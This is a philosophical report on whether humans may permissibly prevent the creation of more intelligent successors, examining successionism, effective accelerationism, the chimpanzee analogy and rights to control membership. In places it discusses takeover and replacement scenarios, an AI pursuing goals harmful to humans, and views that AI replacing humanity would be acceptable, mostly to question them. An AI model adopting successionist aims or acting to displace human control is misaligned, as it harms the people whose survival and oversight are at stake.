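# Whether humans may prevent the creation of more intelligent successors

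## What is being judged, and what could make it wrong

Humans may one day be able to create beings more intelligent than themselves. These might be artificial minds running on computers, or people changed so much by genetic engineering or brain implants that no present human could keep up with them. Some computer scientists and philosophers hope for such beings, and a few think humanity should hand the world over to them. Others want governments to ban their creation. The question that comes before most others in this dispute is whether it would be morally permissible to stop more intelligent beings from ever existing.

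In this report, a successor is a being, artificial or descended from humans, that is more intelligent than any present human and could take over humanity's leading place. A machine that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. Prevention means stopping successors from coming into existence. An act is permissible if it is not wrong to do. Spending Saturday gardening, for example, is permissible even though it is not required and there is surely a better use of the day.

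### How the question arose

The idea that machines might replace people, and that this might not be bad, is older than the present AI industry. The 2024 commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, and to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote about robots inheriting the earth in *Scientific American* in 1994. Later writers defended it on different grounds. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued that artificial creatures might lead better lives, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton appealed to the course of history. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, quarrelled with Elon Musk over whether siding with humans was a prejudice.

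Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça offered a more cautious version in 2024, in the article that commentary discusses. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and propose artificial successors as a fallback in case runaway climate change or a highly lethal pandemic wipes out humanity.

The phrase "worthy successor" comes from Daniel Faggella, who hosts an interview series on what should come after humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a guest in The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. Faggella would not accept every machine as a successor. In *AI After Us*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) interviews Faggella, and they discuss whether it matters if an AI can feel anything and which succession scenarios to avoid.

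In September 2025, an invitation-only symposium in New York discussed building a worthy successor. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported on it the following May in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said, "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Samuel remarks that this is a normal thing to say in most circles, but the event's theme was an AI that would be much more than a tool. Her article openly opposes replacing humanity with AI and calls for a new humanism "before the 'AI successionists' win". The podcast The Gray Area, on which she discussed the article, describes successionism as a growing movement.

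Successionism is the view that humanity should accept or welcome being succeeded by artificial minds. One explanation of its appeal, from the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, is that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. That may be true of many people who hold the view, but it has no bearing on whether the view is correct, since people can come to a true belief because it comforts them.

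Successionists and their critics also often misunderstand each other. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk's sentence fits that reading, but it also fits a future in which the machines leave for the stars and humans stay alive on Earth.

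### Creating successors, being replaced by them, living with them

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates the two readings. Creating a posthuman species, or becoming one, is a different step from letting that species replace humanity. Someone can accept creation and reject replacement, a position Torres calls the coexistence view. Here replacement means that successors exist and humans die out, and coexistence means that both continue.

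Torres, a severe critic of the whole project, thinks coexistence would not last, because humans would be obsolete in science, economics and politics but would go on using resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes. This forecast about motives assumes that powerful beings would treat uselessness as a reason for removal. They might not, if their makers had given them other concerns or if they developed such concerns on their own. But the forecast can still matter morally. If creating successors would very probably lead to our replacement, then whatever is bad about replacement is also a reason against creating them. That reason is weaker if successors could easily exist without replacing us.

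What is bad about replacement depends partly on how it happens. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humans disappear, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. The process might be a massacre, or it might be peaceful. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to have no children, so that the species dies out over about 120 years. The philosopher David Benatar calls violent extinction a killing-extinction and voluntary extinction a dying-extinction, and he accepts only the second.

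Torres uses the term "equivalence views" for positions on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, and holds such a view with some qualifications. On "further-loss views", the empty world afterwards is also bad. Derek Parfit, the best-known defender of this idea, thought the step from 99% of humanity dying to 100% was far worse than the step from peace to 99%, because if everyone dies, the whole future is lost too. Successors might carry on science, art and moral life, which would prevent some of the further losses but do nothing for the people killed in the process.

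The word "human" is also ambiguous. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on superintelligence, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. On definitions like these, as Torres points out, a machine could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction". Two people who agree that humanity must survive may therefore want opposite outcomes. Here, "humans" always means members of our own species, and the definition of replacement depends on that.

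Successors could also come about in different ways. AI successionists want new machines that are not descended from us. Torres documents that many others in the technology industry hope for transformed humans instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of digital human minds that might help humanity get past its physical limits. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* describes a "benign" extinction, in which every individual becomes posthuman and the species disappears without anyone dying, and contrasts it with the ordinary "malignant" kind. People have long disagreed about whether an uploaded brain would be the same person or only a copy with the same memories. Anyone who thinks it would be only a copy would not consider extinction by uploading benign.

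Losing the leading place is also different from dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. He does not want this, but he much prefers it to what he fears most, "that we might all die". Such rule would count as coexistence, since the definition requires only that humans continue to exist.

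Loss of human control is a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that one can lose it at one level and keep it at another. People might still run their families and towns while having no say in where civilization was heading. The paper also argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. So preventing the creation of more intelligent successors would not guarantee human control. It would not guarantee human survival either, and in the disasters that Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind, it would remove the fallback.

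### Preventing, killing and confining

Preventing the creation of more intelligent successors concerns beings who do not yet exist. It is like a couple's decision not to have a child, which kills nobody. Nearly everyone distinguishes that decision from having the child and smothering it, which is murder, although the world ends up without that child in both cases. Likewise, an argument that prevention is permissible does not justify destroying or imprisoning a successor who already exists.

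People conflate these acts when they discuss successionism. Samuel, whom Torres quotes, defines successionists as people who hold that it is wrong to keep the machines down, or even to align them with human values (design them to pursue what humans want). Keeping a machine down means restraining something that already exists, while aligning it means deciding what sort of thing will exist. Someone could think it gravely wrong to confine a conscious machine and for that reason think it best never to build one, just as parents who know they would have to keep a child locked in a cellar have a strong reason not to conceive.

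It is sometimes unclear whether an act prevents a successor from being created or destroys one that already exists. For example, a company might halt a half-finished training run, or delete the stored file of a system it has never switched on. Whether anyone exists in these cases depends on what it takes for a mind to begin.

Prevention may also be permissible without being required. A defender of prevention who claims that humanity must refrain from creating successors needs an additional argument, for instance that creating them would put everyone's life at risk without people's agreement.

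### How to judge prevention

An act is permissible unless a duty or a right forbids it. People ordinarily reason about each other's conduct this way. Nobody has to justify taking a walk unless, for example, the path crosses a neighbour's garden or the walker promised to be at the hospital at that time. To judge prevention, we therefore look for duties or rights that might forbid it, and there are four places to look.

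Prevention might wrong the successors themselves. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to them in particular, as a thief wrongs the owner of a bicycle. This charge succeeds only if a being who never exists can have a complaint.

Preventing the creation of successors might instead be wrong because it forfeits value that we have a duty to secure, even if it has no particular victim. A collector who burns a Rembrandt he owns may violate no one's rights, but many people would still say he did something wrong. This argument depends on two premises, that a world with successors would be better and that humans must bring about the better world. One can accept the first and deny the second.

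Prevention might also be wrong because it defies something that evolution, history or the universe demands. Someone who makes this charge has to show that such a demand exists and why anyone must obey it. A religious believer who thinks that God wills the succession would be making the same kind of charge.

Finally, prevention might wrong other people who are alive now or who will live in any case. Sick people might lose cures that successors would have found, and researchers might lose the freedom to pursue their work.

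Strict utilitarians reject the starting point. They hold that people must always do whatever produces the best result, so no act can be permissible but second-best. On that theory, the Saturday gardener has probably done wrong. The theory does not need separate treatment, because its only objection to prevention is the charge about forfeited value, but readers who hold the theory will find that charge much harder to answer than others do.

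A ban on building successors needs a justification beyond the one a researcher might have for declining to build one, because the researcher coerces nobody, while a government must enforce the ban with inspections, fines and ultimately prison. Similarly, a couple may choose to have no children, but that does not by itself entitle them to stop their neighbours from having any. The usual justification for a ban is that it protects others from serious harm that no milder measure would prevent. If the cases differ, it is because a successor might endanger other people and the neighbours' baby would not.

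### Whose interests count

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, whereas scratching a parked car wrongs only the car's owner. Many philosophers say the capacity to feel is enough for moral status, while others base it on reasoning or self-awareness.

Philosophers use "person" to mean a being with the moral status that people usually credit to a normal adult human. Personhood doesn't depend on species, so an artificial mind could be a person. A being's personhood limits what others may do to it. A vet may put an ailing old dog to sleep on its owner's decision, but a doctor may not do the same to an old man on his daughter's decision.

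Moral status protects only beings who have it, and a being must exist to have it, which matters for prevention because a prevented successor never exists. If a successor would be a person, we would have to treat it as one once it existed. Whether that also gives us a reason to create it is a separate question.

### Two ways to compare futures

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists whichever choice is made. Suppose a couple with two children decide not to have a third, and the whole family is content. On this view, the outcome is no worse than if they had had the third child, because the family has lost nothing and there is no third child for whom it could be worse.

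On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, whoever has it. If the third child would have been happy and the rest of the family no worse off, then the world with the study is worse by the amount of that child's happiness.

The two views can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a well-being of 10, for a total of 1,000. If the village doubles to 200 and crowding lowers everyone's well-being to 6, the total rises to 1,200. On the total view, the village should grow. On the person-affecting view, growth is no improvement, because the only people who exist either way are the original 100, and each of them has lost 4. Much of the disagreement about prevention has the same structure, with humans as the original villagers and successors as the newcomers.

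Utilitarians have long disagreed about this. Torres recalls that Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who holds a person-affecting view, concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. The two differ on whose happiness to count. One can also accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes but deny that anyone has a duty to bring about the best one, just as one can admit that a larger donation would do more good without thinking oneself obliged to make it.

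The person-affecting view runs into the non-identity problem. A choice that determines who will exist may make the future worse without making it worse for anyone. Suppose a woman is taking a medicine that will give her child lifelong migraines if she conceives now. If she waits three months, her child will be healthy. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait. But a child conceived three months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. Waiting would therefore not have been better for the child with migraines, whose life is well worth living, because he would not have existed.

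Choices about successors have the same structure, since a different design, or the same design built twenty years later, would probably produce different individuals. The problem makes it hard to say that a decision wrongs the successor it produces, so long as that successor's life is worth living. It also gives us reason not to assume that a choice is permissible just because it leaves nobody worse off.

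### Greater intelligence, and what does not follow from it

Successors are by definition more intelligent than humans. Much of the enthusiasm for them depends on the further assumption that they would be happier, better behaved or more important, which intelligence alone does not guarantee.

The first consideration is the successors' well-being. A chess program can defeat every living grandmaster, but we have no reason to think it enjoys winning. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* extends the example to a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Each makes unprecedented advances in its own branch of science or culture, with no conscious observer to notice, and the commentary questions how much value this would have. It allows that if knowledge, achievement and the satisfaction of desires are good in themselves, apart from how they feel, an unconscious successor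 might possess these goods. But it supposes that few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote brilliant books, and that seems right. This shows only what people would choose for themselves, however, and someone who believes in such goods could reply that people choose badly here. If successors were conscious, most of the doubt would go, though intelligence would still not be enough to make them happy, as it often isn't for humans.

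We can't safely infer virtue from intelligence either. Intelligence helps a being achieve its goals, which may be anything. The same commentary borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer infects all of humanity with the disease to find the cure faster. Given the goal, the method isn't stupid. Bostrom has argued more generally that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An opponent may answer that a sufficiently powerful mind would discover what is morally right and then do it. That requires both that there is a moral truth for reasoning to discover and that a mind that grasps it will act on it. Successful swindlers are evidence against the second assumption, since they understand very well what their victims will feel and deceive them anyway.

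Moral status is the hardest of the three, because intelligence does seem relevant to it. Most people rank a human above a dog and cite the human's mental powers as the reason. If greater mental powers raise us above dogs, still greater powers might raise a successor above us. Some philosophers accept this and speak of post-persons, hypothetical beings with a higher moral status than persons. But people do not treat moral status as rising with each increase in intelligence. A hospital does not give a professor a bed ahead of a porter because she is cleverer, and her pain matters no more than his. Among humans, at least, the mental powers that matter appear to work as a threshold, and everyone above it has equal status. There might be a second, higher threshold, but anyone who believes in one has to say which capacity marks it and why that capacity should change what others may do to a being.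 Showing that a successor scores higher on tests of reasoning would not establish either point.

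## The chimpanzee analogy, and how a society differs from a species

Many people feel it would be petty to refuse to create successors, and they often explain the feeling by comparing us with apes. Some population of apes gave rise to humans, who then overtook every other ape. If those apes had stopped this, there would have been no medicine or music. That seems a terrible loss, and we now appear to be in the apes' position.

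### The argument

A newcomer to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, raised the question in *Is AI risk assessment too anthropocentric?* If apes had controlled whether humans evolved, should they have allowed it? The newcomer thought that apes would probably have been better off without us, wondered whether our arrival was nonetheless good for the earth or the universe, and reached no conclusion. Someone who feels surer can turn the question into an argument:

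1. It would have been wrong for apes to block the emergence of humans.
2. We stand to our successors as apes stood to us.
3. So it would be wrong for us to block the emergence of our successors.

The argument includes no account of which duty the apes would have breached, and it may work without one. Without a theory of privacy, a man can know that it is wrong to read his colleague's diary and correctly infer that he shouldn't read her letters either. But the inference works only if reading the letters is wrong for the same reason, and it would fail if she had published them in a newspaper. So we have to ask what, if anything, would have been wrong with the apes' refusal, and whether the same thing would be wrong with ours.

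The physicist Guillaume Verdon, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), extends the comparison to the whole history of life. Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. He writes that human intelligence and civilization would never have emerged if "every species in our evolutionary tree was scared of evolutionary forks from itself".

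This causal claim is plausible if we imagine species that could act on such a fear, but it doesn't follow that acting on it would have been wrong. Humans would probably not have evolved if the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago had missed the earth. Nobody concludes that we should let the next asteroid hit us for the sake of whatever might evolve afterwards. Verdon could answer that an asteroid would kill billions, whereas a new form of intelligence need not kill anyone. That is a good answer if humans and their successors would coexist, but the asteroid is a fair comparison if the successors would replace us.

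### Being glad that we exist

Being glad to exist is weak evidence for the premise about the apes, though it is why the premise seems obvious to many people. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp would not exist without the war, but she can be grateful for her life and still think that starting the war was wrong.

Whoever benefits from an outcome will be glad of it. If Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago, had survived and our own ancestors had died out instead, Neanderthal philosophers might now cite Neanderthal music as proof that things went well. If the apes had blocked humans and their own descendants had later learned to talk, those descendants would be thankful for the block. So our gladness about how things went doesn't show that this was the best outcome.

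Knowing how things turned out also distorts our judgment of the choice. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to think the ending they were told had been likely all along, an error called hindsight bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey later found a related error. People thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died than if the patient lived, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases.

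We make two mistakes about our own origin. We see symphonies and vaccines as the natural result of a cleverer ape, and we think an ape who stood in the way would have been foolish or wicked. Even a far-sighted ape could not have foreseen vaccines. At most, it could have predicted that some of its relatives would become cleverer, want the same food and be hard to resist. Given what the ape could have known, caution looks reasonable.

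Verdon asks us to make this error in advance when he predicts that people will one day look back on attachment to the human form as we look back on geocentrism, the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They may, but the people looking back will be those who gained from the change. Evidence that anyone with a telescope could check showed that geocentrism was false, and it would have been false even if its supporters had written all the later history books.

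A defender of the analogy can drop the appeal to gladness and claim instead that human lives are worth more than the lives of apes. This argument is better because it doesn't depend on who is judging. Humans can keep friendships for fifty years, plan their lives and regret a wrong. In a fire, most people would save a child before a chimpanzee. Some philosophers suspect this is prejudice, but we can grant for the moment that it isn't.

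Even so, the premise doesn't follow. The greater worth of human lives would show that the apes would have done wrong only if there were a duty to bring more valuable lives into existence, even when this harms one's own kind. People don't usually recognise such a duty. A couple who could have had a daughter who became a brilliant surgeon do nothing wrong by staying childless, though the world would have been better with her in it. Whether a much larger gain could create such a duty is a question about the value of the future, which the comparison with apes doesn't help to answer.

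Samuel denies that humans and their replacements can be ranked on a common scale. Value, she writes in Vox, is "always value to someone", and humans are valuable to themselves. One can reply to the analogy on the same grounds that our ape ancestors had no duty to make room for us, because whatever is valuable about us was not valuable to them. A commenter replying to the newcomer on LessWrong argues similarly that human evolution was good by human values, perhaps bad by ape values, and had no moral value apart from these.

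The principle that value is always value to someone can't settle the matter alone. A successionist can accept it and still insist that the apes should have counted us, because human lives are valuable to the humans who live them. Samuel would need to add that beings who might never exist have no claim to be counted.

An act can be wrong only if the one who does it can grasp reasons against it. Real apes couldn't, so the premise also asks us to imagine apes who foresee the arrival of humans, discuss it and vote on it. Such apes would already be persons, with language, some sort of morality and perhaps, before long, science. If they declined to bring humans about, the world would still contain beings who argue, tell jokes and look after their sick. Their refusal seemed terrible because we pictured a planet on which nobody ever understands anything, and the example no longer involves such a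 planet. A defender can say that the imagined apes would never have achieved as much as humans have. But then the premise is that persons act wrongly if they refuse to make way for more gifted persons, which is far from obvious and close to what the argument was meant to prove.

Our judgment of the apes also depends on how we imagine them preventing humans from evolving. If they hunted down unusually clever infants, we would call that wrong, but only because they were killing infants. Preventing the creation of successors would be more like some apes choosing different mates so that no human line ever began, and it is hard to see whom they would have wronged.

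### What happened to the apes

People who fear advanced AI use the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Stuart Russell called it the gorilla problem. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) writes in *AI risk management* that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human line around ten million years ago, and so brought about their own marginalization. Gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes with us, but what happens to them now depends on us.

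Chimpanzees have also fared badly. Perhaps a million or more lived in Africa at the start of the twentieth century. Published estimates of the wild population now range from about 170,000 to a little over 400,000, while there are more than eight billion humans. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes the chimpanzee as endangered and its western subspecies as critically endangered. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the western population had fallen by about 80% between 1990 and 2014.

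Apes who could have foreseen this would have had an excellent reason to stop us. A person may lawfully lock his door against burglars without showing that their lives are worth less than his. Likewise, the apes could have admitted that human lives would be richer than theirs and still have refused to risk losing the forest. Both uses of the analogy are consistent with the facts, since humans gained a great deal and apes lost a great deal. But anyone who says that the apes' refusal would have been wrong has to explain why they should have borne the loss.

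Hindsight can mislead us here too. If the apes should not be judged by symphonies, which nobody could foresee, then we should set aside chainsaws for the same reason. That leaves the general danger of sharing a habitat with a cleverer competitor, which is a reason for caution but much less vivid than the figures.

In one respect, the danger is worse for us than it was for chimpanzees. No ape alive when the human line began lost anything by it, because the chimpanzees who lost their forests were born millions of years later. Our successors might arrive within the lifetimes of people already alive, who could be harmed.

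Some AI researchers think the comparison misleads us about the danger. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, discusses Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's view that humans want to dominate because evolution shaped us to, and that machines we build would have no such drive. On this view, we might have reason to fear creatures that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not our own inventions. The paper notes that others consider this reassurance false.

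The history of chimpanzees suggests that a machine without any lust for power could still harm us if its goals conflicted with ours. Few humans ever set out to dominate chimpanzees, but many harmed them through indifference. Farmers and loggers wanted land and timber, hunters wanted meat, and people spread infections to the apes. On the other hand, some people do care about chimpanzees and have set up reserves and sanctuaries for them, and we might be able to make successors who care about us more reliably.

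Another objection is that the analogy generalises from a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but don't rule them and are fairly often killed by them. The writer knows of no general pattern of the cleverest animal in a region controlling it. Something special seems to have happened between humans and other animals, and we can't assume it will happen again between successors and humans.

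One commenter adds that real conflicts are seldom like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and cites the Hawk–Dove game. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals so often stop short of a fight to the death. In the game, two animals want the same prize. A Hawk fights for it and a Dove backs down, and two Hawks who meet risk serious injury. If the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10, a population settles at 40% Hawks (4 divided by 10) and 60% Doves. Aggression doesn't take over, because the more Hawks there are, the more often they meet and injure each other.

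The model explains why two stags may part without bloodshed. It applies much less well to chimpanzees and a logging company, because it works only if each side can hurt the other, and chimpanzees can do very little to the company. Whether humans could still hurt their successors would depend on how much more capable the successors were.

### Cousins, ancestors and makers

The simplest problem with the claim that we stand to our successors as apes stood to us is that chimpanzees are our cousins, not our ancestors. Humans and chimpanzees both descend from apes that lived perhaps six to eight million years ago, and both lines have been evolving ever since.

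The difference matters because the two uses of the analogy depend on different apes. Our ancestors seem to have had little reason to block us, since they have eight billion living descendants. One reply to the LessWrong newcomer says that we are still apes and have done well by our forebears' standards, while rival species might be resentful. Another suggests that our ancestors, if they could have understood the question, would have welcomed greater abilities in their great-grandchildren. The same writer doubts whether they would have approved of what we did with those abilities, or whether that question has an answer, since so much depends on which values we attribute to an imagined ape clever enough to consider it.

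Chimpanzees have grounds to complain about humans, but none of their ancestors ever chose between having chimpanzee descendants and having human ones. So when a successionist says that apes should have accepted us, the apes in question are our shared ancestors, who lost nothing. The apes whose fate pessimists mention are our cousins, who had no part in our creation after the two lines split.

Whether we would be our successors' ancestors or their cousins depends on how they came about. If every family became gradually more intelligent over several centuries, we would be ancestors. Sam Altman's hope that people will merge with machines is similar. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 blog post in which he wrote that the alternative was to start up digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", which would make us cousins. Even a merger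 might leave many people on that branch. A biologist whom Samuel met after the New York symposium was enthusiastic about merging with AI but told her that only a select group of humans would make it through. Everyone else's children would then be related to the successors much as chimpanzees are to us.

Apes also didn't set out to make us. Campanella contrasts apes, which produced humans by chance, with people who are deliberately trying to build a machine that outsmarts us, and Altman wrote in the same post that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". People are responsible for what they make in a way that an ancestor species can't be. If a car's brakes fail because of a design flaw, we blame the manufacturer, but we don't blame anyone for the way a leopard turned out. Anyone who builds a successor therefore has to answer for what it does, and so has a reason for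 caution that apes didn't have.

The ability to design successors can also count in favour of creating them. The apes, if they could have chosen at all, could have chosen only between humans as they turned out and no humans. We might be able to choose what our successors care about, or wait until we can. But engineers now have less control than the word "design" suggests. They train a neural network by adjusting it repeatedly until it performs well, and they only partly understand the result. They don't write each of the system's goals by hand, though they do choose the training and can decide not to start it.

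The chimpanzee analogy compares a decision humans would make to an event that apes had no choice about. No ape considered whether humans should exist, so none allowed it or refused to.

### A society can outgrow its members

Humans are a species, but they also live in societies, and they would decide about successors through institutions such as schools, courts and parliaments. This makes it still harder to believe that we are in the position the apes were in, for three reasons. Culture lets a society do things that are beyond the natural abilities of its members. People in a society can weigh reasons and give them to one another. And a self-governing people has the right to decide whom it admits. Anthropologists have supplied most of the evidence about culture, and political philosophers have defended the right to control membership. Applying these ideas to successors takes further reasoning,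 which is open to challenge.

Culture is cumulative when each generation learns what earlier ones found out and adds to it. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, as when the young watch their elders crack nuts with stones. But chimpanzee techniques don't build up over the centuries into anything a single chimpanzee couldn't have worked out. Human techniques do, so most people can learn arithmetic even though very few could have invented the numerals.

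The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* that knowledge accumulated over generations, more than raw brainpower, separates us from other apes. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises some of his evidence: chimpanzees do better than people on certain tests of working memory, and European explorers repeatedly died in places where local people lived comfortably. For example, Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia in 1860–61, starved beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people had long fed themselves. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but it gave them little nourishment because they didn't prepare it the same way. Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge the Yandruwandha had built up over several thousand years.

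Knowledge of this kind can also disappear. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit of north-western Greenland. Although their brains had not changed, the survivors no longer knew how to build kayaks or make bows. They went without both for some forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

If Henrich is right, the analogy overlooks that a society can advance without its members becoming a different species. Apes' descendants had to become a different kind of animal before they could do astronomy, but humans who want more astronomy can build another telescope and train more students. People today have brains much like those of people 50,000 years ago, yet they have eradicated smallpox and walked on the moon. A world without successors could therefore still advance.

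Someone can reject successors without wanting to keep humanity and civilization in a static equilibrium, which Verdon warns is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Verdon's own theory makes room for this. He describes civilization as an organism made up of smaller organisms such as companies and states, and calls capitalism a form of intelligence that directs resources to where they are useful. If that is true, an intelligence greater than any single human's already exists and is still growing, though all of its members are human. Verdon would add that civilization must eventually leave the planet and that minds will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars. That may be so, but this argument is about space travel and doesn't depend on the chimpanzee analogy.

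Cumulative culture also affects what we mean by a more intelligent being. Someone in the forum discussion complains that people confuse the intelligence of a modern educated person with that of humanity, or of a randomly chosen prehistoric human. A successor could outthink any single human and still be less capable than all of us together, with our libraries and laboratories. A chimpanzee troop has no comparable store of knowledge to make up for its members' limits.

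A large enough difference in speed might leave humans as helpless as a difference in kind would. This makes it too comforting to infer, as one commenter does, that no machine could ever be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. The commenter argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and that since humans already do, a machine could only do it faster. Another participant in the discussion imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual. The world would become overwhelming within a few days of one's own life. Machines can also copy what they know in minutes and needn't lose it all at death, whereas training a human expert takes twenty or thirty years.

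A society also can't always make up for what its members lack. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with expert advice. Some discoveries might require one mind to consider more at once than any human can, and more accumulated knowledge wouldn't help with that. So cumulative culture weakens the claim that blocking successors would be like blocking all further progress, but it doesn't show that humans could achieve everything successors could.

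### Weighing reasons

A species is, roughly, a population of animals that can breed with one another. It has no procedure for making collective decisions. When one species gives rise to another, no member has weighed what would be gained and lost, and the species cannot give reasons for the change.

People in a society can do these things, and they sometimes do so when deciding what to do about a technology. In 1975 biologists who had paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms met at Asilomar in California, debated the dangers, and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Many countries have banned the cloning of human babies after long public argument. Whether or not these decisions were right, people made them deliberately and could give their reasons to anyone who objected.

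The Uehiro Centre's *Humane evolution* (2008) describes a similar change on a larger scale. Discussing an essay by the philosopher John Harris, it presents humanity as moving from natural evolution to what he calls enhancement evolution, in which people choose the changes themselves. If people can choose a change, it makes sense to ask whether they may also reject one.

People who refuse to create successors need not be acting from the kind of fear Verdon imagines in his remark about evolutionary forks. Unlike a frightened animal, which can only flee or attack, people can ask whether a danger is real, try a milder remedy and change their minds later. They might ban successors now and lift the ban in fifty years when they know how to build safe ones, but they couldn't reverse their own extinction.

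Humanity, however, is not a single society. It is divided among roughly two hundred states, and no parliament represents them all. Governments also deliberate badly, and their deliberations are often about winning the next election. Being able to reason about a decision means only that people can understand the reasons it is right or wrong. It does not make the decision right, since slaveholders reasoned at length about slavery and were still wrong.

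### Deciding whom to admit

Political philosophers have debated whom a people may keep out, almost always with immigrants in mind. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer treated membership as the first thing a community distributes, because it must settle who belongs before it can share out anything else. He compared countries to neighbourhoods, clubs and families, and argued that citizens, like club members, may generally choose whom to let in. He thought they could not otherwise maintain a shared way of life. But he also held that citizens must help strangers in urgent need when doing so would burden them little, and that they may not bring in foreign workers and govern them permanently as outsiders.

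Christopher Heath Wellman reached a stronger conclusion in "Immigration and Freedom of Association" (2008). He argued that legitimate states have a right to govern themselves, which includes freedom of association and so the freedom not to associate. A woman may turn down any marriage proposal, and a religious congregation may refuse to admit someone who wants to join. On Wellman's view, a country may therefore refuse would-be immigrants, even those fleeing danger, provided it helps them in some other way.

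If such a right exists, it seems to support prevention. Successors who lived among us would be new members of our society, and successors who lived apart would be extremely powerful neighbours. Either way they would change our common life more than any group of immigrants ever has, and we have some claim to decide whether that happens. Refusing successors is in one respect easier to justify than refusing immigrants, because a family turned back at the border has to live somewhere else, perhaps in danger, while deciding never to create successors leaves no successor in that position.

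Neither philosopher was writing about beings who do not yet exist, and a right to control membership is harder to defend when it covers them. Most new members of any society are born into it, and nobody votes on them. If a people could decide about new members in general, it could forbid its citizens to have children, which would be monstrous. A defender can reply that forbidding births means controlling people's bodies and family lives, and that a baby doesn't threaten anyone's standing in the community. Stopping a company from building a successor in a data centre wouldn't control anyone's body or family life, but stopping parents from having a genetically enhanced child would. The right to control membership therefore supports a ban on building artificial successors much better than a ban on having enhanced children, which would need a strong argument from danger to others.

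Critics also doubt that a country is enough like a club. Sarah Fine, replying to Wellman in 2010, pointed out that a state controls a territory and that keeping people out of it can seriously damage their interests, which isn't usually true of a club. Her objection has less force here because a successor who never exists has no interests to damage. It applies more strongly to the living people who wanted successors. They never joined their country as one joins a golf club, and most can't easily leave. A majority that bans successors limits what these people may do, and its authority to do so depends on how it made the decision.

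### Members, or a people of their own

The contrast between species and societies can also work in the successors' favour. Societies outlive their members. France still exists, though hardly anyone who lived there in 1900 is alive now, because each generation raised the next and passed things on to it. If what matters about us is our society rather than our species, a successor might be the next generation.

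The Uehiro Centre describes a future of this kind, in which independent new beings continue our culture while traditional humanity retires from the forefront, "hopefully as proud parents". Vox reported that a researcher from one of the major AI companies went much further over drinks after the New York symposium, saying it would be all right if no humans survived. AI systems are trained on human text, he said, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

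Absorbing our books does not seem enough to make a successor a member of our society. A burglar who steals and reads all of a family's letters will know a great deal about the family without belonging to it. To belong to a society, one has to take part in it, and the other members have to treat one as a participant. A successor that had grown up among people, kept promises to them and argued with them about politics might well qualify, and it would then be hard to call it an outsider merely because of what it was made of.

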